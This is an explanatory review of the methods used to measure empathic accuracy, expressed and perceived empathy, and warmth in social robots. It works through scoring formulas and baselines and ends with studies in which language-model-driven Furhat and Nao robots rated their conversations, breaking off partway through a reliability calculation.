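# Measuring empathic accuracy and perceived warmth in social robots

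## What empathic accuracy and perceived warmth are

A social robot has a physical body and is built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or facial expression. Some remind older people to take their medicine and keep them company; others coach people for job interviews, or listen. Most of these jobs call for something like empathy, which researchers have been trying to give robots since the early 1990s. *Empathy for and From Embodied Robots*, a review of the field, also covers the empathy people feel for robots, but the measurement problem concerns the empathy people receive from them. A robot may be good at working out what a person feels but poor at giving the impression that it cares, or the reverse.

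Suppose a nurse comes home from a night shift and sits down in front of a robot. Her eyelids and the corners of her mouth droop. She is tired, and would say so if asked, but she isn't sad. The robot's software labels her as sad, so the robot turns to face her, leans in, and says quietly that it is sorry she is having a hard time and will keep her company. A second robot's software correctly labels her as tired, but that robot says "You are tired" in a level voice and goes on facing the wall. The first robot's mistake is easy to make, since *Cues of fatigue* found, using photographs, that faces look sadder to human observers after a night without sleep.

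Which robot was more empathic depends on what one measures. *Empathic accuracy* is how closely an observer's inference about a person's thoughts or feelings matches what the person reports. The nurse's report is the *ground truth* against which each robot's inference is checked, and by that standard the flat robot was clearly more accurate. *Expressed empathy* is how empathic a response looks to an outside rater who is not its target. A rater watching a video of the kind robot would probably score it high, partly because the rater sees the same drooping face and may make the same mistake. *Perceived empathy* is how well the nurse thinks the robot understands and responds to her feelings. *Perceived warmth* is how friendly, kind and caring the robot seems to her, whether or not it understands.

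The idea of warmth comes from research on how people judge one another. In *Universal dimensions of social cognition*, Fiske, Cuddy and Glick sort these judgements along two dimensions, warmth and competence. Warmth covers perceived intentions, including friendliness, helpfulness, sincerity and trustworthiness. Competence covers ability, such as intelligence and skill. Reading tiredness off a face is a skill, so any credit the nurse gives the flat robot for it may well count as competence. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* (2026), which applies the two dimensions to teams of humans and robots, adds that people can judge warmth more independently of how well a task went. The kind robot's error therefore need not make it seem much less warm, because it seemed to mean well.

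Perceived empathy doesn't fit neatly under either accuracy or warmth. It includes a judgement about whether the robot understood, which only the nurse can check, because she knows how she feels. But she can check only what the robot's behaviour reveals. The kind robot mentioned "a hard time" and never used the word "sad". That phrase fits a night shift about as well as a bereavement, so she may feel understood and never find out that the software misread her.

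Accounts of empathy disagree on whether kindness based on a misreading counts. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, note that some accounts require accuracy, especially where the target is supposed to feel understood. Many others would still count concern for someone wrongly believed to be sad. Paiva, Leite and colleagues (2017), in *Empathy in Virtual Agents and Robots*, also describe an empathic encounter in a way that allows the observer to respond to an emotion they only imagine the target to feel. Still other accounts require empathy to be communicated, so the flat robot would have little or none. It is more useful to keep the four quantities separate and say which one a given study measured than to argue over the word.

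### The chain from state to outcome

The nurse's interaction with the robot has up to five steps. First, she is in some state, in this case tiredness. Second, the robot makes an inference about that state from its sensor data. Third, it responds. Fourth, she forms an impression of the robot. Fifth, there may later be an *outcome*, a benefit to her beyond her rating of the robot, such as fewer symptoms, more exercise or a lasting relationship.

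| Measure | Where in the chain | Who supplies the judgement | Kind robot, wrong label | Flat robot, right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathic accuracy | Inference, compared with state | The person reports the state; a scorer compares | Low | High |
| Expressed empathy | Response | An outside rater | Probably high | Probably low |
| Perceived empathy | Impression | The person | Depends on whether she notices the error | Depends on whether the right words outweigh the manner |
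| Perceived warmth | Impression | The person | Probably high | Probably low |
| Outcome | After the encounter | Symptom scales, behaviour, time | Open | Open |

Empathic accuracy requires two records, the robot's label and the nurse's report, while the other measures require only one. There are several competing formulas for comparing the two records and producing a score.

The robot's inference can also be hard to obtain. Lim and Yalçin (2026), in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now*, describe a classic design in which perception feeds a behaviour controller, which decides what the robot expresses. If the controller uses an explicit label ("sad", 0.8), an experimenter can read it from a log. More recent systems often use a neural network that maps input directly to behaviour, with no separate controller and no label to read. The experimenter then has to prompt the system for an estimate of what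 the person is feeling, and that estimate may have little to do with whatever produced the robot's response.

The chain can also skip steps. A robot can respond without using any inference about feelings, or make a correct inference that doesn't affect its response. The flat robot comes close to the second case, because it had the right label but its voice and posture barely reflected it.

### Barrett-Lennard's three viewpoints

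Psychotherapy researchers faced the same problem long before anyone built an empathic robot. *The empathy cycle* (Barrett-Lennard, 1981) divides empathy into three phases, each with its own vantage point. The helper first resonates inwardly with what the client is expressing, then tries to convey that understanding. Finally, the client takes it in and either feels understood or doesn't.

Barrett-Lennard's later restatement, *The Phases and Focus of Empathy* (1993), describes what has to happen for one phase to lead to the next. Before the first phase, the helper must attend to the client in a particular receptive way, and the client must be expressing something. Even then, a therapist who understands perfectly may say nothing, because the session is over or because it seems wrong to interrupt an anxious client who is pressing on. A therapist who does speak may be misheard. Barrett-Lennard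 calls these gaps "slippage", and because of them he expected measures from different phases to agree moderately at best. A very close fit would have made him doubt the data. The process also repeats. The client's next remark usually hints at whether the client felt understood, so the helper can adjust. If the nurse said "No, I'm just tired", a robot able to use the remark could try again.

Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011), in *Empathy*, match each of the three viewpoints to a different rater. Therapists rate their own empathy (resonance), outside raters score recordings of sessions (expressed empathy), and clients rate the therapist (received empathy). They list empathic accuracy as a fourth kind of measure, in which the therapist predicts how clients would describe themselves and the researcher compares that prediction with the clients' own descriptions.

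The client's viewpoint applies to robots almost unchanged. *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox* (2026), on a robot that coaches people for interviews, used a short form of Barrett-Lennard's client questionnaire with the word "therapist" replaced by "robot". The person being coached also filled in a separate warmth scale, so the two impressions were scored separately.

The observer's viewpoint also applies to robots, but Barrett-Lennard's account of the second phase, expressed empathy, complicates it. He says that a helper who merely mirrors back the client's words in a concerned manner, with no inner response behind it, is not expressing empathy at all. By that rule, the kind robot may never express any. But an outside rater watching a video can't apply the rule to a robot or a therapist. The rater can score only how the response looks, so "expressed empathy" as a measurement refers only to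 that appearance.

The analogy with a therapist fails for the helper's own viewpoint. Self-rating scales ask people, for example, whether they agree that it upsets them to see someone treated disrespectfully. Suh, Le and colleagues (2025), who work on text chat with language models, point out in *SENSE-7* that nobody can meaningfully interview a system about its empathic traits. A language model will answer the questionnaire, but its answers are little evidence of how it reads or treats anyone. For a robot, empathic accuracy therefore has to replace the self-rated resonance used for a therapist. This keeps one part of what Barrett-Lennard meant by the first phase, the match between the helper's understanding and what matters to the client at that moment, but drops the requirement that the helper experience something.

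### Understanding, sharing and feeling

Psychologists usually separate cognitive empathy from affective (or emotional) empathy. *Reading Thoughts and Feelings in Other People* (Blanke and Riediger, 2019) defines cognitive empathy as understanding another person's thoughts and feelings, and emotional empathy as sharing the feelings. It treats empathic concern, which is caring about the other person's well-being, as a separate component. For example, a doctor may know how frightened a patient is without feeling afraid. Empathic accuracy is part of cognitive empathy. Perceived warmth is closer to empathic concern, but it refers to the concern that a person sees in the robot, which the robot may or may not have.

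Accuracy therefore doesn't wait on the question of whether a robot feels anything. The psychologist William Ickes, whose work revived research on the subject, defined empathic accuracy as the "ability to accurately infer the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* calls this conception "result oriented": it makes no reference to the process that produced the inference. The scorer needs the nurse's report and the robot's label. Whether the label came from fellow feeling, from a classifier or from a rule that anyone who comes in at seven in the morning is tired makes no difference to the score on that one trial. (The rule would fail soon enough with other people, which is one reason why a single correct answer proves little.)

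The definition of empathic accuracy ignores motive, so it doesn't consider whether the observer wishes the person well. A con artist who reads a victim's hopes correctly has high empathic accuracy. *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links* objects to the name "empathic accuracy" because "empathic" suggests care, which the measure does not include.

Whether a machine could feel is still disputed. Lim and Yalçin consider robots in which a low battery or hot motors would serve as bodily distress and a central module would mark such states as good or bad. They doubt that a table of bad states and matching behaviours would amount to feeling. The dispute matters for measurement because people's opinions about it can affect how they rate a robot. Chatbot users in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) judged the inner side of empathy separately from outward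 behaviour. Someone who thinks this way could rate a robot as very considerate but deny that it cares, so the result depends heavily on which of the two a questionnaire asks about.

### What a body adds

Unlike a text chatbot, which can show kindness only through words, a robot can also look at someone, turn towards them, come closer or nod at the right moment. Any of these can seem caring even if the robot has not correctly inferred what the person is feeling. *Invisible Strings* (2026) notes in its account of robot movement that gaze can convey attention and engagement, and a robot with no facial features can still turn its head.

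Timing shows the separation between empathic accuracy and perceived warmth most clearly, because engineers specify exactly what determines it. Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025), in *A Robot That Listens*, gave a Furhat, a robot with an expressive face, the small noises of a good listener ("uh-huh", "oh no..."). The robot makes a noise when the speaker's pitch has fluctuated and an 800-millisecond pause follows, provided the speaker has talked for at least 1.5 seconds and at least three seconds have passed since the last noise. These rules take no account of what the speaker feels. A language model classifies the utterance as negative, neutral or positive only afterwards, so that the robot can choose between "oh no" and "oh wow". Other designers have gone further and placed such noises at pseudo-random moments.

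The model in *Real-time Generation of Various Types of Nodding for Avatar Attentive Listening System* (Kato, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) predicts a listener's nods directly from the audio of both speakers, without first estimating emotion. It predicts half a second ahead whether the listener should nod, and whether the nod should be small, large, or large with an initial upward swing. To create the training data, the actor who had earlier spoken through the android ERICA in listening sessions watched the recordings and performed a listener's gestures to them. The model thus learned when an attentive person nods without any labels for what the speaker felt. It drives an on-screen avatar, but the same predictions could move a robot's neck.

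The body also gives the robot more to infer from. *Breaking the 15% Barrier* (2026) lists signals besides speech that a robot can pick up from a user, including distance, body orientation, posture, gaze, head movement and smiling. It treats a smile as an observable behaviour, not as a direct reading of an inner state. This caution is sensible, because the nurse's drooping eyelids, which a camera picks up and a chatbot would never see, led the kind robot to the wrong answer. More signals make better inferences possible but don't guarantee them, whereas leaning in and speaking softly conveys warmth more or less regardless of whether the inference is right.

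### Proxies

A *proxy* is a measure that someone uses in place of the thing they want, because it is easier to collect. Suppose the company that makes the nurse's robot wants her to be less lonely a year from now. It can't wait a year to choose between two versions of the software, so it asks for a rating after each conversation instead. A loose connection between the rating and loneliness may be good enough for describing existing robots, but it becomes a problem under *optimisation pressure*, the repeated selection or training of a system for a higher score on some measure. Any change that raises the rating then survives, however it does so. Better inferences might raise it, but so might a gentler voice and better-timed nods, which are probably easier to achieve and would leave the inferences unchanged. Targeting accuracy would not solve this, because accuracy is also a proxy. A robot could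 become superb at telling tired from sad and still face the wall. Barrett-Lennard's slippage applies at every link between the measure and the outcome, so at any of them a system can improve on the measure without making the nurse less lonely.

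## How to score the accuracy of an inference about someone's state

Suppose the nurse now talks to a robot for twenty minutes after every shift, and a researcher wants to know how accurately it infers her state. The researcher first chooses which state the robot should infer, then what will count as the truth about that state. The researcher then collects the robot's guesses and the nurse's reports without showing either one the other's answers. Finally, the researcher scores the guesses and compares the result with what a robot with no information about her would score.

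A person's state can be described by a label ("worried"), a thought in their own words ("I never charted that dose") or a position on a scale. Emotion researchers often use two scales, *valence* (negative to positive) and *activation* (calm to excited). The researcher also has to specify the period being judged. If the robot guesses how the person feels right now and the person reports on the whole conversation, their answers can differ even when both are correct.

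### Whose record counts as the truth

Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, argue that researchers have little choice but to use the person's own report as ground truth, because thoughts and feelings are subjective and only the person who has them can say what they are. The report is still fallible. The nurse may not notice that she is tense, or may not want to admit to a machine that she is close to tears. She may rate a feeling 5 that someone else would rate 3. Every request for a rating also interrupts the conversation the researcher wants to study.

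It is much easier to have other people label recordings, and large emotion datasets typically contain only labels of this kind. These labels record the outward signs of emotion. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, compared them with self-reports for a set of monologues whose speakers rated themselves right after talking. They used the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two sets of numbers are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was .30 for valence and −.04 for activation, so observers' ratings of how worked up speakers were had essentially no relation to the speakers' own ratings.

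Written text gives similar results. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, had 123 social media users label the emotions in 729 of their own posts, then gave the posts to other people and to five language models. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, ranged from 0 to .45 depending on the emotion. The users labelled what their posts expressed, so agreement about what they had felt could be even lower. In customer-service chats, *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) found an average agreement of .21 between annotators and participants on Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance.

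Annotators who agree with one another may still be wrong. For example, three people might see the nurse's drooping eyelids and all incorrectly write "sad". The language models that Li and colleagues tested agreed with one another more consistently than the human annotators did, but they agreed only modestly with the people who wrote the posts.

The timing of a self-report may matter too. In a second dataset, El-Tawil and colleagues found much closer agreement between speakers and observers (.56 for activation and .78 for valence). They think the likely reason is that these speakers rated themselves after watching their recordings. Someone who watches herself on video sees what an observer sees, and may partly rate the face on the screen instead of the feeling she remembers. But the speakers were also acting, which makes feelings more visible, and two datasets aren't enough to separate these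 explanations. If watching the recording does change the ratings, that would be a problem for both of the standard methods described below, in which people report their feelings while watching themselves.

Physiological measures are useful because the nurse can't adjust her heart rate to be polite. But a fast pulse may come from fear, delight or climbing stairs, so it is a poor guide to what she feels. Comparing two people's physiology doesn't solve the problem. Qaiser et al. (2023) note in *Shared hearts and minds* that when one person tells another about something painful, their arousal may rise together or move in opposite directions. A listener whose arousal doesn't match the speaker's may therefore still be empathising.

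Annotators' labels and pulse readings are worth collecting alongside the nurse's own report, but they can't replace it. A researcher who has only annotators' labels can still publish a useful result, but should call it agreement with observers.

### Ickes's method

William Ickes and colleagues published the best-known way to collect both records in 1990. Two people talk while a camera records them. One of them, the *target*, then watches the recording, stops it wherever they remember having had a thought or feeling, and writes it down. Some researchers instead stop the recording at fixed intervals, such as every 30 seconds. The *perceiver* watches the same recording, paused at the same points, and each time writes down a guess about what the target was thinking or feeling.

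The perceiver can be the other person in the conversation or a stranger who sees only the recording. Schroeder, Husman and Hodges (2025), in *Inferential accuracy in classroom contexts*, explain that researchers use strangers when they want a standard test, because many perceivers can then judge the same target. Such a test would allow a fair comparison between two versions of a robot's software, or between a robot and a person. Testing the robot on its own conversation is closer to real use, but the score then comes from a single target. Blanke and Riediger point out that nobody knows how well such a score would generalize to a different partner, whereas perceivers' scores on a standard set of recordings are usually acceptably consistent across targets.

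Both records consist of words, so judges have to compare them. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, four judges gave each guess 0 for different content, 1 for similar content and 2 for essentially the same content. The perceiver's score is the points earned as a percentage of the points available. If the nurse stops the recording ten times and the robot gets three guesses right, comes close on four and misses three, it earns 10 points out of 20, or 50%. That would be a good score, since the men in the couples study averaged about 20% when guessing their partners' thoughts.

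Ten vague guesses that earn one point each score 50%, the same as five 2s and five 0s. Suppose a nurse writes "worried I gave bed 12 the wrong dose", and the robot guesses at every stop-point that something at work is bothering her. It may well earn a point most of the time without following her thoughts at all. Researchers should therefore publish how many 0s, 1s and 2s a perceiver got, along with the percentage.

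Judges usually agree well on the coding. *The Role of Cognitive and Affective Empathy in Spouses' Support Interactions* reports a reliability of .85 for five judges, where 1 would be perfect. *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm* reports .83 for thoughts and .96 for feelings. These figures measure only how consistently judges compare two pieces of text, not whether the target's report was honest or complete.

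Much of a perceiver's success in this method comes from listening. Schroeder and colleagues cite several studies in which perceivers were more accurate when they had access to the target's words, even without a picture. A robot with good speech recognition and a poor camera could therefore score well. It could also score well by repeating what it hears, since guessing "exhausted" after the nurse says "I'm exhausted" requires no inference. The simplest remedy is to mark the moments when the nurse names her state outright and score them separately.

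### Rating feelings moment by moment

In 1992, Robert Levenson and Anna Ruef introduced a method that replaced written thoughts with a dial. Jamil Zaki, Bolger and Ochsner later used it in *It Takes Two* (2008), in which 14 people talked on camera about emotional events in their lives. The speakers then watched their recordings and moved a slider between 1 (extremely negative) and 9 (extremely positive) to show how they had felt at each moment. Thirty-three strangers watched 20 clips each and used the same kind of slider to show how they thought the speaker was feeling.

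To score how closely a perceiver's line matched the speaker's, Zaki and colleagues first averaged each line over five-second periods. They then removed the part of each value that carried over from the one before, because feelings drift slowly and any two slowly drifting lines can look related by accident. In essence, they replaced each value *x*ₜ with *x*ₜ − ρ*x*ₜ₋₁, where ρ is the share that carries over. Finally, they correlated the two lines to get one score for each perceiver and clip, 660 in all. The average was .47, but individual scores ran from −.82 to .99, so a single clip is weak evidence about a perceiver. Perceivers were more accurate about speakers who described themselves as emotionally expressive.

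The study left out speakers whose own ratings hardly changed, because a correlation requires ratings that vary. But a robot in someone's home will meet people who feel much the same all evening, and this method can't score how accurately it infers their state.

The two methods also measure different skills. Ickes's method tests knowledge of what the nurse is thinking about and which emotion she feels, while the slider tests only knowledge of when her mood improves or worsens. Hodges and colleagues know of one study that used both methods, and the scores were uncorrelated. A claim that a robot has "high empathic accuracy" is therefore incomplete unless its maker names the method.

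### Tracking, bias and average error

Even when both records are numbers, researchers can compare them in several ways, and the results may conflict. Suppose the nurse rates how tense she is on a 7-point scale at five moments in one conversation. One robot makes a new guess of her rating each time, while another always guesses 4.

| Moment | Nurse's report | Responsive robot | Error | Constant robot | Error |
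|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | +2 | 4 | +2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | +1 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | +1 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | +1 |

*Tracking accuracy* is how well the guesses rise and fall with changes in her state. The responsive robot tracks her very well, with a correlation of .95 between its guesses and her reports. *Directional bias* is a constant tendency to guess too high or too low. Her reports average 4 and the responsive robot's guesses average 5, so its bias is +1. The *average error* is the average size of the errors, regardless of direction. The responsive robot's errors are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 1 in size, so its average error is 1.0.

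The constant robot has no bias, because 4 happens to be her average. Its average error is 1.2, not much worse than the responsive robot's 1.0, even though it answers 4 whatever she feels. Its correlation is undefined because the formula divides by the spread of the guesses, which is zero. In practice that counts as no tracking. A company that published only the average error could make these two robots look almost equally good.

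The correlation is incomplete too, because it doesn't measure constant bias. If the responsive robot had guessed one point lower throughout, its correlation would still be .95, but its average error would drop to 0.4. The correlation also doesn't measure how far the guesses move, but the slope does. For each extra point of tension the nurse reports, the guess rises by 0.6 of a point on average, so the robot understates her ups and downs. The concordance coefficient combines tracking, bias and spread in one number, which is .63 for the responsive robot and 0 for the constant one. It is useful for ranking robots, but it can't be used to tell which of the three needs fixing.

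The kind of error that matters depends on the robot's job. A constant bias is acceptable in a robot that only needs to notice when she is getting tenser, so that it can change the subject, but not in one that alerts someone whenever her tension reaches 6. In this conversation, the responsive robot would have sent two alerts, one of them when she reported a 5.

### The truth and bias model

The psychologists Tessa West and David Kenny put tracking and bias into a single equation, the *truth and bias model*. For one person it looks like this:

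*J* − *M* = *b*₀ + *t*(*T* − *M*) + *bB* + *e*

*J* is the robot's guess at a given moment, *T* is the nurse's report, and *M* is the average of her reports, here 4. Because the equation subtracts *M* from both the guess and the report, *b*₀ is the directional bias. *t* is how strongly her real state raises or lowers the guess. *B* is anything else that might affect the guess, measured from its own average, *b* is the strength of that effect, and *e* is whatever remains.

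If we leave *B* out at first, the line that best fits the responsive robot's guesses is *J* − 4 = 1 + 0.6(*T* − 4), so *b*₀ is the bias of +1 and *t* is the slope of 0.6. At the first moment she reported 2, for which the line gives 4 + 1 − 1.2 = 3.8. The robot guessed 4, so *e* is 0.2. For the constant robot, *b*₀ and *t* are both zero.

Now suppose the robot's guesses also depend on how loudly she speaks. She speaks at her usual volume for the first three moments, more loudly at the fourth and more quietly at the fifth, so *B* is 0, 0, 0, 1 and −1. With loudness in the equation, *b*₀ stays at 1, *t* falls to 0.5, *b* is also 0.5, and nothing remains for *e*. At the fourth moment, for example, 4 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 6, which is what the robot guessed. (Real data never fit this neatly.)

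The slope fell from 0.6 to 0.5 because she tended to be louder when she was tenser, so the robot partly tracked her tension by tracking her volume. It is debatable whether the robot should get credit for the 0.1 of accuracy that came from her voice. A raised voice is a reasonable sign of tension, but it will mislead the robot when she is shouting to be heard over the washing machine.

In research on people, *B* is often the perceiver's own state. *Assumed similarity* means judging another person's state by one's own, which can be right by coincidence. If the nurse's husband assumes she is tense because he is, he will be right whenever both of them are tense. With his own tension as *B*, the coefficient *t* shows how much his judgment changes with her tension when his own stays the same. A robot has no mood to project, but one trained on annotators' labels might reproduce the annotators' projections.

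### Cronbach's warning

In the early 1950s, researchers commonly had a judge fill in a questionnaire as they thought another person would, and used the gap between the guesses and the real answers as a measure of empathy. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, took that gap apart algebraically and found four components. Applied to a robot that guesses several feelings for several users, they are:

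- *elevation*: whether its guesses are, overall, about as high as the users' reports;
- *differential elevation*: whether it knows which users give higher answers in general;
- *stereotype accuracy*: whether it knows which feelings are stronger among users in general;
- *differential accuracy*: whether it knows which user is unusually high or low on which feeling.

Suppose the nurse reports 6 for tired and 2 for sad, and her retired neighbour reports 4 for each. A robot guesses 5 for tired and 3 for sad for everyone. These guesses match the average report for each feeling, so the robot's stereotype accuracy is perfect. Its elevation and differential elevation are also perfect, because its guesses for each person average 4, as do that person's reports. Its four guesses correlate .71 with the four reports, even though it has no differential accuracy.

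Cronbach's own illustration used eight candidates for interviewing jobs, who interviewed one another and then predicted one another's answers. Their predictions of which questions would get higher answers on average correlated .74 with the truth, but their predictions of how individuals would differ from that average were much less accurate. Some judges seemed consistently better than others at predicting these individual differences, with a reliability of .73 across questions. When Cronbach split this further, he found that judges were consistent in how widely they spread their guesses (.79), but hardly at all in how well they put people in the right order (.18). He said himself that eight people are too few to generalise from, but the example shows that a judge's habit of answering can be mistaken for insight into other people.

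The effect of spread follows from a formula. If the guesses have the right average, their mean squared error is

*s*² + σ² − 2*rs*σ

where *s* is the standard deviation of the guesses, σ is the standard deviation of the reports and *r* is the correlation between them. The error is smallest when *s* equals *r*σ, so the weaker the correlation, the closer together the guesses should be. Take a robot whose guesses correlate .40 with the reports and vary just as widely. Its squared error is 1.2σ². A robot that always guesses the average has a squared error of σ², so it wins although it knows nothing about changes in anyone's state. Cronbach concluded that a teacher with poor information about individual pupils should treat them more or less alike. For robots, it follows that choosing by squared error favours cautious guesses unless tracking is fairly good.

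The algebra also undermined some findings about assumed similarity. Researchers scored it by comparing a judge's guesses with the judge's own answers, and scored accuracy by comparing the same guesses with the other person's answers. Since the guesses go into both scores, the two can correlate even if everyone answers at random.

Cronbach recommended measuring the components separately. Most accuracy researchers instead abandoned the topic for more than 25 years, according to Zaki and Ochsner (2011) in *Reintegrating the Study of Accuracy Into Social Cognition Research*. That was an overreaction, partly because stereotype accuracy is useful in its own right. In *Reading Between the Minds*, 161 people inferred the thoughts of new mothers, and guesses that fitted the stereotype of a new mother were more accurate, particularly when the real thought was also typical. A robot that starts by assuming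 people are tired after a night shift will often be right, so there is no reason to discard that assumption, but its maker shouldn't describe the resulting guess as a reading of an individual nurse's state.

### Baselines and corrections

The simplest baseline is a constant guess, which should be based on other people's reports or on earlier sessions. The constant robot in the worked example had an unfair advantage because its answer matched the nurse's average for that conversation, which isn't available until the conversation is over. When the reports are labels instead of numbers, the constant guess is the most common label. If people report "neutral" at 70% of moments, a robot that always answers "neutral" is right 70% of the time, but its kappa is zero.

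In a stricter test, the researcher shuffles the pairings, so that the robot's guesses are scored against the wrong reports, and checks how much worse they do. If the nurse and her neighbour swap reports, the stereotyping robot's correlation is still .71, so none of that correlation came from telling the two people apart. In Ickes's method, judges can code some guesses against thoughts from the wrong stop-point, without knowing which pairs are genuine. The points these mismatched pairs earn measure how much the robot gains from vague guesses.

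Shuffling the order of moments within one conversation tests whether a robot's inferences track changes in the person's state. The responsive robot's average error is 1.0 in the true order and 1.56 across all possible orders, while the constant robot's is 1.2 in any order. Only 4 of the 120 possible orders give the responsive robot a correlation as high as .95, so chance would produce that result about once in 30 times. This is encouraging for five moments, but a real study needs far more. For slider ratings taken every few seconds, shifting one whole series in time relative to the other is a better test, because shuffling would destroy the slow drift that makes accidental correlations likely.

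Pooling data from several users can also make a robot seem to track changes in their states when it only knows how they differ on average. Suppose one user reports 1, 2 and 3 during a conversation and another reports 5, 6 and 7. A robot that always guesses 2 for the first user and 6 for the second gets a correlation of .93 over the six moments, without detecting a single change in either user. A within-person analysis removes the differences between users by subtracting each user's average report from their reports, and the robot's average guess for that user from its guesses. The guesses in this example then all become zero. With many users, a multilevel model can fit the truth and bias equation to all of them together, giving an average *t* and an estimate of how much *t* varies from person to person. Knowing who is generally tense may still be valuable, but it is a different skill from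 noticing that someone has become tenser.

### How a high score can be wrong

If the robot says "You seem tense" before the nurse gives her rating, she may adjust the rating to fit. Suppose each of her five ratings moves halfway towards the responsive robot's guess. The ratings become 3, 4.5, 6, 5.5 and 3.5, and the average error falls from 1.0 to 0.5, although the robot's guesses have not changed. To prevent this, the software should store each guess with a time stamp, and the nurse should give her rating before the robot responds.

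When a participant reports her feelings afterwards from a recording, as in Ickes's method, the robot's remarks can still influence her report, because she hears them again while trying to remember how she felt. Muting the remarks helps a little, but a better check is to include some conversations in which the robot doesn't comment on feelings. Her ratings can also leak to the robot if they go into the same log as the conversation, because a language model may read them before making its next guess.

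The list of emotions can also be too coarse. If the only options are happy, sad, angry and neutral, the tired nurse may pick "sad" as the nearest word, and a robot that misread her face as sad is then scored as correct. Merging categories has a similar effect, since a robot that mistakes grief for mild disappointment isn't marked wrong if both count as sadness. A longer list helps only if it includes the right words. The list Li and colleagues used has 27 emotions but doesn't include tiredness. Letting people answer in their own words, or at least choose "none of these", would show when no word on the list fits.

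Many tests use posed expressions instead of felt states. *Recognition of Emotion from Verbal and Nonverbal Expressions* used tests of both kinds. In one, ten professional actors express 14 emotions while saying meaningless syllables, in clips of one to three seconds. The correct answer is the emotion the actor meant to show, whether or not the actor felt it. The other test uses clips of two to three minutes in which women describe emotional events from their own lives. Blanke and Riediger note that people tone down their anger in real interactions and rarely show the full-blown anger of posed expressions.

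A high score on a quick test of recognising emotional expressions can't be assumed to indicate empathic accuracy, which takes longer to measure. *Emotion recognition accuracy only weakly predicts empathic accuracy in a standard paradigm* compared people's scores on both, and none of the correlations gave evidence of a link. Robots might differ from people in this, but a robot's maker would have to show that by testing it with people who report their own feelings.

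## How accurately current robots read the people they talk to

Few researchers have scored a robot's inferences against reports from the people it talked to. Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) did so in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, first with transcripts of old conversations and then with a robot that rated its own conversations as they happened. The language models were fairly good at identifying who had enjoyed talking to the robot. Their ratings of how comfortable people felt ran opposite to people's own reports, and it isn't clear whether the models or the scoring caused that.

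### Twenty-five conversations with a Furhat

The transcripts come from *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (Irfan, Miniota and colleagues, 2024). Twenty-five older Swedish speakers each chatted for about seven minutes with a Furhat robot running GPT-3.5. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how satisfying, fun and interesting the conversation was, and whether "it felt strange talking to the robot".

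Lockwood and colleagues translated the transcripts with Google Translate and gave them to five language models, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They told each model that it was the robot and asked it to rate statements such as "The human appeared to enjoy talking with me". Each model rated every conversation five times, producing 625 sets of ratings. In the table, comfort is the strangeness rating reversed, so a 5 for strangeness becomes a 1 for comfort.

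| Item | People's average | Models' averages | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 4.00 | 3.32 to 4.00 | .46 to .72 |
| Satisfaction | 3.29 | 3.56 to 4.06 | .18 to .65 |
| Interest | 3.20 | 3.38 to 4.36 | .34 to .67 |
| Comfort | 3.00 | 3.60 to 4.14 | −.44 to −.67 |

The 625 sets of ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because they cover only 25 people and the models gave nearly the same answers each time. With 25 people, a correlation of .72 has a 95% confidence interval from about .45 to .87. The models' ratings were also less spread out than people's ratings. But the more capable models generally did better on the first three items, and all five models are now well behind the strongest available, so a robot built today might do better.

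VADER, a much cruder program from 2014 that scores text with a list of positive and negative words, did almost as well on enjoyment, reaching .67. It reached .56 for satisfaction but only .33 for interest. Much of what the models detected may therefore have been whether people used pleasant words.

### Four conversations with a Nao

In the live test, four members of the lab each talked for about eight minutes with a Nao, a small humanoid robot running Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model received a transcript of the person's speech and, for three of the four, camera images of their face. After each turn the person and the robot rated the conversation without seeing each other's ratings, and both rated it again at the end.

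Their final ratings of enjoyment averaged 4.50 on both sides. For strangeness, the people's average was 3.50 and the robot's was 1.25. Almost all of the gap came from two people whose conversations turned to souls:

- The first person asked whether software is like a soul that can exist without a body. This person's final rating for strangeness was 5, and the robot's was 1.
- The second also got on to souls and consciousness, and rated the conversation stranger as it went on, from 2 up to 5. The robot's rating stayed at 2 throughout and was 1 at the end.
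- The third talked about fears and a difficult day. The final ratings were 2 and 1.
- The fourth played a guessing game, then told the robot "I don't want to talk to you." The robot cut its enjoyment rating from 4 to 2 and raised strangeness from 1 to 3. The averages imply that both sides gave strangeness a final rating of 2.

The robot detected when someone said outright that they had had enough, but not when two people found a friendly conversation increasingly odd. All four participants worked in a robotics lab, so the study can't show how common this is.

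### Did the models get comfort backwards?

Lockwood and colleagues think the models misclassified engagement as comfort. People tend to show enjoyment in what they say, but they can find a conversation strange without mentioning it. By this scoring, seven of the 25 older adults found the conversation both very enjoyable and very strange, and the models rated all seven as comfortable. These people often talked about the novelty of chatting with a robot, and the models apparently counted their curiosity as comfort.

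This plausibly explains how a model could miss strangeness, and it fits the live conversations well, but it doesn't explain a correlation of −.67. If the transcripts contained no sign of strangeness, the correlation should be near zero. A strong negative correlation means that the transcripts did contain the information and the models rated it in the wrong direction. Mistaking engagement for comfort would produce that correlation only if the most engaged people were also the least comfortable.

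The original data suggest the opposite. Irfan and colleagues reversed the strangeness item and found a Cronbach's alpha of .84 for the four items together. Alpha measures how strongly the items in a questionnaire go together. If *r* is the average correlation between items, and the items have similar spreads, then for four items

.84 = 4*r* / (1 + 3*r*)

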